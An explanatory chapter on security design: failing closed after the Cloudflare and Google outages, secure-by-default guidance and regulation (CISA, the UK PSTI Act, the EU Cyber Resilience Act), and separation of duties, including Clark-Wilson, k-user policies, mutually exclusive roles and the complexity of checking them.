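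Like an old OCSP answer, an old policy can be out of date, so it may still admit a clerk whom the company has just dismissed. The owner can limit this risk by setting a maximum age for the saved policy, perhaps one hour for viewing balances and a few minutes for releasing money. The program also needs to store the policy on disk, because a copy held only in memory is lost when the program restarts, and that is often when the program needs it.

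Testing a new policy file before using it matters as much as keeping the old one. A program might reject a file that has blank fields or has suddenly doubled in size. Each test could have caught one of the bad files of 2025. These tests mainly guard against accidents, because a policy can pass them and still grant the wrong permissions.

### Reduced service and emergency actions

A system can also keep running with fewer functions. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces NIST's security controls, includes one called safe mode, in which a system runs only selected functions, such as those that still work with limited power or a slow connection. In safe mode, the payments service could let clerks add transfers to a queue but not release them. Customers would wait longer, but an attacker would gain little from disabling the check.

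Staff must still be able to take the actions needed to repair the fault. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so in both outages the failure also kept some engineers from the tools they needed. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel used one of the services that failed in November, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings.

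Many organisations have a "break glass" procedure that lets named people raise their own permissions in an emergency. Before the outages, Cloudflare restricted this access to a handful of people and a few tools. It has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Wider emergency access makes repairs faster but gives attackers more accounts worth stealing. Limiting this access to a short list of actions reduces that risk. For the payments service, the list might contain freezing an account, restoring the previous policy and switching off a faulty rule. None of these sends money, although restoring an old policy could bring back a permission that somebody had withdrawn for good reason. Each use should alert other staff, and the extra permissions should expire within hours.

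Staff also have to test emergency controls in advance. Google's off switch worked in June. Cloudflare's equivalent is a "killswitch" that disables a misbehaving rule. In December, its engineers followed the standard procedure for using it, but nobody had ever used it on the type of rule they were disabling, and doing so triggered the bug.

### Introducing changes in stages

All three outages involved a change that spread across a worldwide network within seconds. Both companies already released new software gradually, but they treated settings and policies as data and sent them everywhere at once. Google has promised to send out such data in steps, with enough time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical programs switched off until engineers enable them.

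Cloudflare has built a system called Snapstone, which sends a change to a small share of the network, watches for errors and automatically reverses the change if they appear. The company now updates free customers first for some services. AI code reviewers also check every proposed change against its written engineering rules. One rule bans code that assumes an operation has succeeded instead of handling the error, the shortcut that crashed the new software in November. Cloudflare believes that this work would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, because a gradual release would have exposed either fault while it affected few customers, but it is the company's own judgement.

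Releasing changes gradually delays protection. Cloudflare refreshes its bot file every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods. If an administrator withdraws a stolen account's permissions in stages over an hour, the thief can keep using the account wherever the change hasn't arrived. Urgent withdrawals therefore need a faster route, limited to simple changes such as blocking one named account, so that a mistake can't lock everyone out.

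### What the official controls require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies and many companies use. Control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", requires an organisation to name the failures it is planning for, the components they affect and the state each component should enter. The system must also preserve enough information to restart with little disruption. Because the organisation chooses the state for each component, the control does not require every system to fail closed.

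The payments service might fill in the blanks as follows for a permissions server that stops answering:

| Action | Response to the failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| View an account balance | Use the saved policy for up to one hour | A short delay in withdrawing access does limited harm |
| Enter a transfer | Accept it and hold it | No money moves yet |
| Release a transfer | Refuse | The loss may be large and permanent |
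| Export customer records | Refuse | Nobody can recall a leaked file |
| Freeze an account | Allow named staff to do it through a separate login | A delay could help a thief |

A companion control, SI-17, covers what people and systems do next. The organisation lists failure conditions, such as a loss of communication between critical components, and a procedure for each. The procedures include alerting the operators and giving them specific instructions, such as to restart the system, shut down a process, call a particular person or do nothing. At the payments service, an engineer who receives an alert at night should not have to work out whether it is safe to switch off the permission check.

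For firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, NIST offers a stricter additional requirement called "Fail Secure". When such a device fails, it must not let in outside information or release information without authorisation. An organisation that adopts this requirement can't choose to let a broken firewall pass traffic, however serious the interruption.

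## What makes a product secure by default, and does it reduce attacks?

Default deny and failing closed help only if someone has turned on the checks. With many products, the customer has to do this and may not know the setting exists. When a product is secure by default, the manufacturer has already turned on the checks for every customer.

The main international guidance is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in April 2023 and expanded that October, together with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from 12 other countries. The guidance calls a product secure by default if it resists the most common attacks "out of the box without added charge", and compares these protections to the seat belts in every new car.

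The agencies treat secure by default as one part of secure by design, which means building a product from the start to give reasonable protection against attackers. In the full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also publishes, they distinguish between hardening the code, adding security features and choosing default settings. In the payments service, a programmer hardens the code by writing the login page so that nothing a visitor types can alter a database command. A second login step is a feature, and shipping the software with that step switched on is a default. A default can't repair bad code, because a bug that lets attackers skip the login page lets them skip the second step too.

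The agencies want manufacturers to stop shipping products with a shared password. The installer should have to choose a strong one, or each device should come with its own. Multi-factor login, which asks for something besides a password, should be on for administrators unless they opt out. Security logs and single sign-on, which lets staff use one company account for many products, should cost nothing extra. Because every new setting gives users one more thing to understand, the agencies say a manufacturer should ideally build in the safest option instead of offering a setting.

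### A database server, setting by setting

Suppose the company behind the payments service buys a database server to hold its records. Five settings determine much of the server's exposure to attack on the first day.

| Setting | Weak default | Safe default | How an administrator would deliberately change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network binding | Answers on every network address (`0.0.0.0`) | Answers only programs on the same machine (`127.0.0.1`) | Add the one internal address that the payments program uses |
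| Login | No password, or `admin` on every copy | Will not start until the installer sets a strong password | Use a separate option, with a warning, to allow access without a login |
| Encryption | Accepts unencrypted connections | Refuses them | Permit them from one named machine until a set date |
| Logging | Off | Records logins, refusals and changes to permissions | Reduce the detail, which the server records as a change |
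| Updates | The administrator must find and install them | Installs security updates automatically | Postpone them for some days, or switch them off and receive reminders |

Network binding determines which of a machine's addresses a server answers on. If the default is every address, anyone on the internet can reach the database unless a firewall blocks the connection. In January 2017, attackers found tens of thousands of MongoDB databases open to the internet with no login required. They deleted the contents and left ransom notes. From version 3.6, released late that year, MongoDB accepted connections only from programs on its own machine unless the administrator changed the setting.

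The safe binding is inconvenient because the payments program probably runs on a different machine. Almost every customer will have to change the setting, and a hurried administrator may type `0.0.0.0` because it works at once. The other defaults matter most then. The server could reject connections from other machines until a password is set and encryption is on. Redis, another widely used database, has a similar "protected mode", which rejects outside connections if the administrator has set neither a password nor a specific address.

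The server can encrypt connections by default using a certificate it creates during installation, which prevents eavesdroppers from reading the traffic. But the payments program can't distinguish that certificate from an impostor's until the administrator gives it a way to verify the real one.

### Hardening guides and loosening guides

Many manufacturers ship products with weak settings and a hardening guide, a document that explains how to make the product safe. The CISA guidance lists several faults in this approach. Customers may not know the guide exists. Some guides assume long experience in security, and a few involve writing code. Attackers can also read the guide to learn which weaknesses to look for in installations where nobody followed it.

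They recommend a loosening guide instead. The product starts in its protected state, and the guide explains in plain language what the customer risks by relaxing each setting. An entry for the database server might read:

> If you **allow unencrypted connections**, anyone who can watch traffic between the two machines can read customer records and passwords. You need this setting only if you run version 3 or earlier of the reporting program. The permission should cover only that program's address and end on a set date.

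An administrator can show this entry to the executive who would be accountable for a leak. Customers may ignore a loosening guide, just as they ignore a hardening guide, but if they ignore the loosening guide they keep the safe settings.

The agencies also ask manufacturers to track the length of their hardening guides and shorten them with each version by making the recommended settings the default. They suggest field tests of the remaining instructions, in which manufacturers watch customers try to follow them.

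### Default passwords and the Mirai botnet

In 2016, a self-spreading program called Mirai showed the damage that shared passwords can do when it took over cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses. When another device answered, the infected one tried ten username and password pairs from a list of about 60, many of them factory settings. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other systems with traffic. In October 2016, one such attack on the internet company Dyn made many well-known websites hard to reach.

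Mirai's list of 60 password guesses would have been nearly useless against devices with their own random passwords. Few owners would have thought to change a camera's password, and some could not, because the manufacturer had permanently fixed it in the software. Unique passwords would not have stopped the versions of Mirai that criminals soon built to break into routers through software flaws. Manufacturers can prevent such attacks only with better code and prompt updates.

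### What happened when vendors changed a default

Microsoft's decision to block macros in Office shows how attackers respond to a new default. A macro is a small program inside a document, and for years criminals emailed Word and Excel files containing malicious macros. Office displayed a warning with a button that let the recipient run the macro. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. Users who need a macro can still unblock the file through its properties, and administrators can approve a trusted folder or publisher.

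*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email filtering company Proofpoint, compares the attacks the company saw in October 2021 and June 2022. The number of campaigns that used macros fell by about 66%, while the number that used Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images, rose by nearly 175%. Windows marks files that arrive from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files with that mark. At the time, files inside a disk image didn't carry the mark, so Office didn't block their macros. Microsoft fixed this later in 2022.

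Proofpoint's figures are good evidence that criminals gave up a favourite method, but they don't show that fewer people ended up with malicious software. The timing also complicates the comparison, since much of the fall came before most users had the new setting, perhaps because criminals were preparing for a change that Microsoft had announced. Microsoft started to disable an older type of Excel macro in January 2022. It began the main change in April with a preview version of Office, paused it in July after users complained, and resumed it later that month. A few groups also send a large share of these campaigns, so a decision by one of them can noticeably change the total.

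The evidence on multi-factor login measures harm more directly, because it counts compromised accounts. In 2021 Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in its second login step and required it for 2 million YouTube creators. In *Making You Safer with 2SV* (2022), the company reported a 50% fall in compromises among these users. Google had chosen accounts that already had a suitable backup method, such as a phone number, and it gave no figure for similar accounts that it had not enrolled. Some of the fall could therefore reflect a change in attacks during the year, but that change would have to be very large to halve the number by itself.

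Microsoft has reported a larger difference, but from a weaker comparison. Since October 2019 it has switched on a group of settings called "security defaults" for new organisations that use its cloud login service. These settings require staff to register for a second login step and block older login methods that don't support one. In *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* (2022), Microsoft's Alex Weinert wrote that organisations with the settings suffered 80% less compromise than its customers as a whole. But that wider group includes many large companies, which are attractive targets and use more detailed controls instead, and organisations that turned the settings off because an old program needed a weaker login. Including them would make the settings look more effective than they are.

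Attackers have also found ways around the second step. Some use a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code to the real site within seconds, then steals the cookie that keeps the victim logged in. Others send approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one out of weariness or confusion, as happened to a contractor for Uber in 2022. Microsoft responded with another default. Since May 2023, its phone app has required users to type a number shown on the login screen, which the victim can't see because it's on the attacker's screen.

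The effect of Amazon's April 2023 change to the defaults of its file storage service is harder to judge. New stores, called buckets, had always been private. Data leaked because customers later opened buckets to the public, by mistake or without thinking about what was inside. Amazon now also turns on the Block Public Access setting for every new bucket, which overrides any later rule that would open it. A customer who wants a public bucket has to remove the block first and then grant access.

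Amazon's April 2023 default applied only to new buckets, and its web page for creating buckets had already blocked public access by default for several years. The number of exposed buckets would therefore fall slowly even if the new default worked perfectly. A fairer test would compare buckets created with other tools just before and just after the change, once both groups had been in use for the same length of time. Without that comparison, the case for the change rests mainly on the same reasoning as the case for an explicit deny.

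### Safe defaults for programmers

Programmers depend on defaults too, because they build products from other people's components. A web template is a page with gaps that a program fills with data. Suppose a customer of the payments service enters program code as a display name. If the template inserts it unchanged, the code runs in the browser of every clerk who opens that customer's page, and it can do anything the clerk is allowed to do there. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

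A template system can prevent most such attacks by escaping its output, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning to the browser. For example, it turns `<` into `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a bracket instead of reading as the start of an instruction. In older systems the programmer had to request this at every gap, so a site with 200 gaps needed 200 correct decisions. Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, reversed the default in version 3 (2010) and now escapes all text unless the programmer marks it as safe.

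React, a widely used library for building web pages, also escapes text by default and calls its main exception `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The name serves as a very short loosening guide. Reviewers can also search for it to find every use of the exception. If developers had to request escaping instead, a forgotten request would leave nothing to search for. The default doesn't cover links whose address begins with `javascript:`. Such an address can contain code, and escaping leaves it unchanged.

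Some evidence suggests that automatic protections work better than optional ones. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same web application, which separate teams had written in three programming languages. Protections that a framework applied automatically appeared to prevent the flaws they targeted, while those that programmers had to apply themselves were of little value. Nine versions are too few for a precise estimate, and the teams differed in skill as well as in tools. But all the teams were building the same product, so differences between products can't explain the results.

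The CISA guidance recommends templates that automatically escape user input, and parameterised queries, which send data to a database separately from the command that uses it. It suggests that companies give their developers components like these, so that the easiest way to write a program is also safe.

### Objections from vendors and customers

Changing a default can break working installations. For example, an old reporting program that supports only unencrypted connections may fail when a new database requires encryption. The agencies still advise manufacturers to remove unsafe features, even when that causes "breaking changes". Microsoft's pause over macros suggests that a vendor with many business customers may find this advice difficult to follow. Microsoft introduced security defaults more gradually, for new organisations first and for many existing ones from 2022. A gradual rollout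 leaves the oldest installations, which often have the weakest settings, exposed the longest.

Safe defaults also cost the vendor money, because it has to help customers who can't log in. Customers bear most of the cost of a break-in, so the vendor has a reason to choose the convenient setting even when the safe one would cost everyone less in total. The agencies concede that their approach may raise development costs and that smaller manufacturers may struggle with it. They predict that lower spending on repairs and maintenance will make up for this over time.

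Users may also switch the protection off. Suppose 10,000 companies install a product with a second login step, and one in ten ever changes the setting. The step ends up on at 1,000 companies if it starts off, and at 9,000 if it starts on. If instead the step interferes with other software at 40% of the companies, and only those companies turn it off, 6,000 keep it. That is still six times as many as when it starts off, but administrators at the other 4,000 have learned to regard security settings as obstacles. A manufacturer can find the conflict in field tests and fix it before changing the default.

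For users who weaken a setting, the agencies propose reminders modelled on a car's seat-belt chime. For example, an administrator without a second login step might have to acknowledge the risk at each login. People learn to dismiss warnings they see every day, so these reminders suit only a few dangerous settings.

Some vendors charge extra for security features. The agencies object particularly to the "SSO tax", the higher price some vendors charge for connecting a product to single sign-on. Vendors argue that few customers request such features and that they cost money to maintain. The agencies reply that every feature costs money to maintain, and that vendors rarely charge extra for keeping a customer's data intact.

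A break-in at Microsoft in 2023 strengthened their argument. Hackers entered the email accounts of about 25 organisations, including US government departments. The State Department discovered the break-in using detailed logs that came only with a more expensive subscription, so an organisation on a cheaper plan could not have made the same check. After discussions with CISA, Microsoft agreed to give the logs to more customers at no extra cost.

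### The American pledge

CISA couldn't require manufacturers to follow its guidance, so it asked them to commit publicly. In May 2024, dozens of software companies signed its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which has seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords. Companies that sign agree to make a good-faith effort for a year and publish any measurable progress, but the pledge isn't legally binding. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but companies complained that the agency was in effect trying to regulate them.

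Halfway through the first year, Jack Cable, who helped to run the programme, told The Record that it had "exceeded expectations" (*CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration, and the two remaining leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, accepted the Trump administration's resignation offer in 2025. CISA's acting director said then that the agency still supported the principles but that its approach would "evolve". In October 2025, Security Boulevard's *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond* still listed helping manufacturers to build secure equipment as part of the agency's role.

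Companies have kept signing the pledge since the team that created it left. More than 250 had signed by the time Lord and Zabierek resigned, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) put the number at 367 in June 2026. Buyers can use the list to decide which questions to ask a supplier, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many products have changed. CISA also has fewer staff to check. It was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it published a four-year strategy in October 2026, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

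Lord and Zabierek started a nonprofit organisation on 9 November 2026 to try to take their government work further, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) point out that AI tools are now uncovering flaws that have sat in products for years. Most of the advice in response tells customers to install updates faster and apply hardening guides. Zabierek and Lord don't consider this advice wrong, but they think customers can't keep pace, and they want manufacturers to remove the causes of the flaws. They also aim to measure the state of software security.

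### Legal duties in the UK and the European Union

The UK has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. The password on a smart camera or television must be unique to that device, or the user must choose it. Manufacturers can't comply by numbering their passwords in sequence. They must also publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The ban would not cover the database server in the earlier example because it is a business product.

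The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more, including most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Annex I of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration only for a tailor-made product. Automatic security updates, where suitable, must be on by default, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out easily. Products must also record security-related activity unless the user opts out.

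The Act's rules on instructions come close to requiring a loosening guide. Manufacturers must explain how to turn off automatic updates and how changes to the product can affect the security of data. They must generally provide security updates for free, but Annex I does not prohibit charging for single sign-on.

The Act also does not list the correct setting for each type of product. According to the compliance firm Sorena, the right configuration depends on the manufacturer's own risk assessment and on the product's intended and foreseeable uses. The maker of the database server would have to foresee that customers will connect it to other machines, and choose its defaults accordingly. A manufacturer that wanted to keep a weak setting could try to justify it in the risk assessment, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how closely the authorities read these assessments. Breaches of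 the Annex I requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The Act takes effect in stages. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, but most duties, including secure defaults, begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Products on the market by then must meet the new requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them, although the reporting duty covers them too. A camera sold in November 2027 with a weak default could therefore remain in use for many years. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the Act by 11 December 2030.

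## How does separation of duties work, and how can it be checked?

Safe default settings do little to stop an employee whose job already includes every permission needed to steal. Separation of duties addresses this problem, and the standard example comes from *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that computer security research had concentrated on keeping military secrets, while businesses cared more about keeping their records correct.

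### Buying goods in four steps

Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into four steps: placing the order, recording that the goods have arrived, recording the supplier's invoice, and authorising the payment. The payment should go out only if the other three steps were done properly.

Suppose an office manager controls every step of a purchase. The manager registers a company with a plausible name, orders 40 monitors from it for €20,000, records their arrival, enters a matching invoice and authorises the payment. Cash falls by €20,000 and recorded equipment rises by €20,000, so the books balance. An auditor who looks only at the computer will find a complete set of matching records. To discover the theft, the auditor has to count the monitors in the storeroom.

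Suppose that only a warehouse clerk can record deliveries. If no monitors arrive, the clerk records nothing, and the payment has no delivery record to match. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, quotes Clark and Wilson's explanation that a computer usually has no sensors to check the outside world, so a company checks it indirectly by giving the parts of an operation to different people. Here, the clerk reports what reached the storeroom and has nothing to gain by inventing a delivery.

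Separation therefore depends on who performs each step as well as how many people take part. In a follow-up paper in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989), Clark and Wilson call separation adequate when no one person can commit significant fraud or error without someone preventing or detecting it. They consider it strongest when the people have different motives and perspectives, as when a clerk in accounts starts a transfer and a supervisor in treasury releases it. Even then, it can fail if the two conspire or if the same false information misleads both.

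### Well-formed transactions

Clark and Wilson let users change important data only through well-formed transactions, which are programs that keep the records consistent. This stops staff from skipping steps by editing the database directly. The payment program, for example, would subtract €20,000 from both cash and the company's debt to the supplier, and record who ran it. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, so a clerk allowed to run the payment program on purchasing records can't run it on the payroll.

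Clark and Wilson also bar anyone who creates or certifies a transaction program from running it. Otherwise, a programmer could write a payment program that ignores missing deliveries from one supplier, certify it as correct, and use it to pay that supplier.

The follow-up paper applies the same reasoning to other technical staff. Programmers should not install the software they write. Administrators who add new users should not know those users' login details or be able to change their access rules, because an administrator with all these powers could invent an employee and act as two people.

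Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, argues for keeping duties separate even when software makes the decisions, such as whether to approve a payment. Sandhu would keep a separate program for each step and make sure that no one programmer can modify them all. He rejects the alternative of letting a single program handle every step, even if its programmer doesn't run it.

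Records can still become inaccurate when goods break or people steal them. Clark and Wilson therefore add a periodic check that the data agree with one another and with the outside world. They compare it to the yearly audit of a company that already balances its books every day. In the purchase example, this check would include counting the monitors.

### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation limits which permissions a person may hold. For instance, a static rule might bar anyone who can place orders from also having permission to authorise payments. Dynamic separation limits what a person may do on a particular order, based on what they have already done on it. An employee might place some orders and authorise payment for others, but never do both for the same order. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992) explains that software can apply a static rule by checking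 only users' roles, but must also check which individual is making the request to apply a dynamic rule.

Static rules can be too rigid in practice. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), describe a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an idle officer will normally help to enter them. A strict static rule forbids this, although the only real danger is that the officer will later verify an invoice they entered. Nash and Poland suggest letting a user perform a step on an item if they have permission for that kind of step and have performed no other step on that item.

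Their method gives each invoice a label with a space for every kind of step. When someone completes a step, the software writes their user ID in that space. Before allowing someone to do another step, it checks whether their ID is already in another space on the label and, if so, blocks the step. If someone later changes the amount on the invoice, the software can clear the verification space, so that the invoice has to be verified again.

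Clark and Wilson thought that dynamic separation would be hard to build because the software has to keep track of which sequences of steps are valid, which combinations of people may perform them, and which sequence each action belongs to. Sandhu thought it "not terribly difficult" if each short-lived record, such as a payment voucher, carries its own history of perhaps a dozen steps. A long-lived record, such as a supplier's account, may have hundreds of entries. The company has far fewer clerks than that, so the software can't require a different person for each entry. Sandhu's solution is to let staff change the account only as a side effect of completing a step on a voucher.

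This works well if one system records the purchase from order to payment. If staff can enter an invoice without linking it to an order, Clark and Wilson's objection still applies, because the software can't identify which earlier steps to check.

Absences cause problems under either kind of rule. Nash and Poland point out that there may be only one authorised person in the office at lunchtime, and that staff will borrow passwords if the rules stop urgent work. They would let a second authorised user repeat the earlier step and replace the original user's ID with their own, so that the original user can do the next step. Sandhu would also let a colleague take over responsibility without repeating the work. This is faster, but it adds no protection if the colleague signs without checking the work.

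Someone who borrows a password can act as two people, which defeats both static and dynamic separation. For this reason, Clark and Wilson considered passwords inadequate where a company depends heavily on correct data. They preferred a physical device that answers a challenge at login, because an employee can lend the account only by handing over the device.

### How Bob pays for his own order

Static separation can also fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has permission to place orders and places one on Monday. On Wednesday an administrator replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments. On Friday Bob authorises payment for Monday's order.

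Bob never held both permissions at once, so an administrator who checked the permissions every day would have found nothing wrong. The company could complete or cancel all of Bob's open orders before changing his permissions, or it could keep a history for those orders alone and refuse Bob any further step on them. A company that relies on static rules therefore needs some dynamic checking, at least when staff move between departments.

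### The k-user policy

Li and colleagues define a static policy precisely. A sensitive task needs *n* permissions, p1 to pn, and the company chooses *k*, the smallest number of users who should be able to complete it together. *k* must be at least 2 and no more than *n*. The policy holds if no set of *k* − 1 users has all the permissions between them:

```
for every choice of k − 1 users u1, ..., u(k−1):
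    permissions(u1) ∪ ... ∪ permissions(u(k−1))
    does not include all of {p1, ..., pn}
```

There is no need to test smaller groups separately, because removing a user from a group can't add permissions to it.

The purchase needs four permissions, and Li and colleagues set *k* at 3, so any two people must lack at least one of the four. They add a second policy under which no single user may both place orders and authorise payments. In their example, three employees get their permissions from the departments they work for:

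| User | Departments | Order | Goods | Invoice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | | Yes | | Yes |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Yes | | Yes | |
| Carl | Engineering | Yes | | | |

Nobody can both order and pay, so the second policy holds. The three-user policy fails because Alice and Bob together have all four permissions.

An obvious repair that satisfies both policies is to move the warehouse job from Alice to Carl. Alice and Bob then can't record deliveries, Alice and Carl can't record invoices, and Bob and Carl can't authorise payments.

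However, Carl can now commit the original fraud without an accomplice. He orders monitors from a fictitious supplier, records that they have arrived and submits an invoice. Bob sees that the invoice matches the order, and Alice sees a complete file and pays. Three people took part, as the policy requires, but two of them relied on records that Carl had invented.

The company therefore needs a third policy, that no single user may both place orders and record deliveries. Carl has to give up ordering:

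| User | Departments | Order | Goods | Invoice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Finance | | | | Yes |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Yes | | Yes | |
| Carl | Warehouse | | Yes | | |

This table satisfies all three policies. Bob still has two steps, which Li and colleagues consider acceptable because an invoice for imaginary goods will fail without a delivery record from Carl. Bob could still buy real monitors from a friend at twice the normal price, because every record would be true. A company can use the definition to test whether it has met its policies, but someone who understands the business has to decide which policies it needs.

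### Mutually exclusive roles

Large organisations usually attach permissions to roles, such as Finance or Warehouse, and assign people to those roles. Two roles are mutually exclusive if nobody may hold both. More generally, an administrator can list several roles and set the maximum number of them that one person may hold.

For the purchase, Li and colleagues use three such constraints:

- A user may hold only one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance.
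- Nobody may hold both Engineering and Finance.
- Nobody may hold both Quality and Finance.

The first constraint requires three different people to record goods, record invoices and authorise payments. The other two prevent anyone who can place orders from authorising payments. Alice's original roles, Warehouse and Finance, break the first constraint. To separate ordering from recording deliveries as well, the company would make Warehouse exclusive with both Engineering and Quality.

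Whether these constraints achieve separation of duties depends on what each role can do. If an administrator adds the payment permission to the Engineering role, every engineer can both order goods and pay for them. No user has gained a role, so the system still detects no violation of the constraints.

Users can also get around a ban on holding two roles together if other roles carry the same permissions. Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), gives an example with two exclusive roles, P and Q, which no user may hold together. Q has two permissions, but role R also has one of them and role S has the other. A user with roles P, R and S therefore has all the permissions of both P and Q. Kuhn proves that exclusive roles prevent any one user from completing a task split between them if the permissions of each exclusive role belong to no other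 role. Kuhn also shows that a system with exclusive roles can't have a "root" role that includes all the others, so a company that wants an all-powerful administrator has to make an exception to the exclusion rule.

The constraints can also be stricter than the policies require. Suppose the company wants to keep buying goods when any one person is absent, so at least two people must have each permission. Five people are enough to satisfy the three policies if two of them only place orders and the other three each have a different pair of the remaining permissions. But the role constraints forbid anyone from having such a pair, so the company needs six people to follow them.

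The word "dynamic" can also mislead software buyers. In the American standard for role-based systems, "dynamic separation of duty" means that a user cannot activate two exclusive roles in the same login session. Bob can still log in as an engineer, place an order, log out, then log in again as a member of Finance and pay for it. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint serves least privilege rather than separation of duty. A buyer who needs dynamic separation should ask whether the product checks who performed the earlier steps on the same order.

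### How hard is the check?

A company that uses exclusive roles has three separate things to check, and Li and colleagues worked out how difficult each one is:

| Question | Difficulty | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Do the users' current permissions satisfy the *k*-user policy? | coNP-complete | When a user gains a role or a role gains a permission |
| Do the users obey the role constraints? | Efficient | When a user gains a role |
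| Do the role constraints guarantee the policy? | coNP-complete | When a role gains a permission in the policy or starts to include another role |

To prove that a *k*-user policy fails, one only has to name the offending users and add up their permissions. Proving that it holds means ruling out every group of fewer than *k* users, and there may be a vast number of them. The problem is "coNP-complete", which means that it is among the hardest of this kind and that no known method solves every case quickly. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) also explains the difficulty informally by the need to consider every set of users smaller than the threshold.

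Role constraints are much easier to check because each one applies to one user at a time. The software counts how many of the listed roles each user holds.

Checking that the constraints guarantee the policy is also hard, because the check must cover every role assignment an administrator might later make. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, where every constraint covers two roles and the policy requires only that no single user have all the permissions. They found this surprising because designers had used exclusive roles for years without questioning whether those roles enforced the policy.

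These results describe the worst case, which many organisations will never encounter. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. If *k* is 2, the bank needs 40,000 checks, one for each user. If *k* is 3, it has about 800 million pairs to check, which a computer can manage. If *k* is 5, there are about 100 quadrillion groups of four, too many to check one by one.

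Even then, the problem is small if the task needs few permissions. Users with the same permissions are interchangeable for this check, and four permissions allow only 15 combinations, not counting the empty one. For the purchase, the bank could sort its 40,000 users into at most 15 groups and compare the groups. The check becomes hard only when a task needs many permissions and *k* is also large.

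### Using a solver

For the question of whether the constraints guarantee the policy, Li and colleagues translate the problem into logic and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of conditions. The solver tries to construct a user who obeys every constraint and can still cheat. To order goods and pay for them, this user would have to meet four conditions:

- The user holds Engineering or Quality, in order to place an order.
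- The user holds Finance, in order to authorise payment.
- The user does not hold both Engineering and Finance.
- The user does not hold both Quality and Finance.

No user can meet all four conditions, so the constraints work. If the company then creates an Office Manager role that can also authorise payments, the second condition becomes "Finance or Office Manager". The solver now finds that a user with both the Engineering and Office Manager roles could cheat. The administrator can add the missing constraint before anyone receives the new role.

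*Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) cites Zelkova, a related tool that already uses a similar kind of solver to check real access policies for Amazon's file storage. The paper points out that such tools need a complete policy before they can start, but organisations write their policies gradually and combine parts that different teams maintain.

A solver can also take too long. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a newer access model that bases permissions on attributes, such as a person's job or security clearance. They proved that checking whether any sequence of permitted changes could give someone new access is also coNP-complete. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but realistic groups of mutually exclusive attributes brought its running time close to the worst case. If a solver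 runs out of time, the administrator should fail closed by rejecting the proposed change.

A sensible routine for most companies is to run the slow check when a role's permissions change and the fast check when a person's roles change. The slow check will rarely run, because roles' permissions change far less often than people's roles do. Its running time also depends on the number of roles, which at the bank was about 3% of the number of users. For a task with a small *k*, such as the purchase, the company can also test the policy itself every night, which catches any mistake in the constraints.

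### What NIST requires

Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to separate, and to define access permissions that support the separation. It doesn't list the duties or set a value for *k*. A list of exclusive roles with no record of what they are supposed to prevent would not meet AC-5, and a solver would have no policy to check.

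NIST adds that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. Otherwise an administrator could grant themselves the payment permission, use it and delete the audit record.

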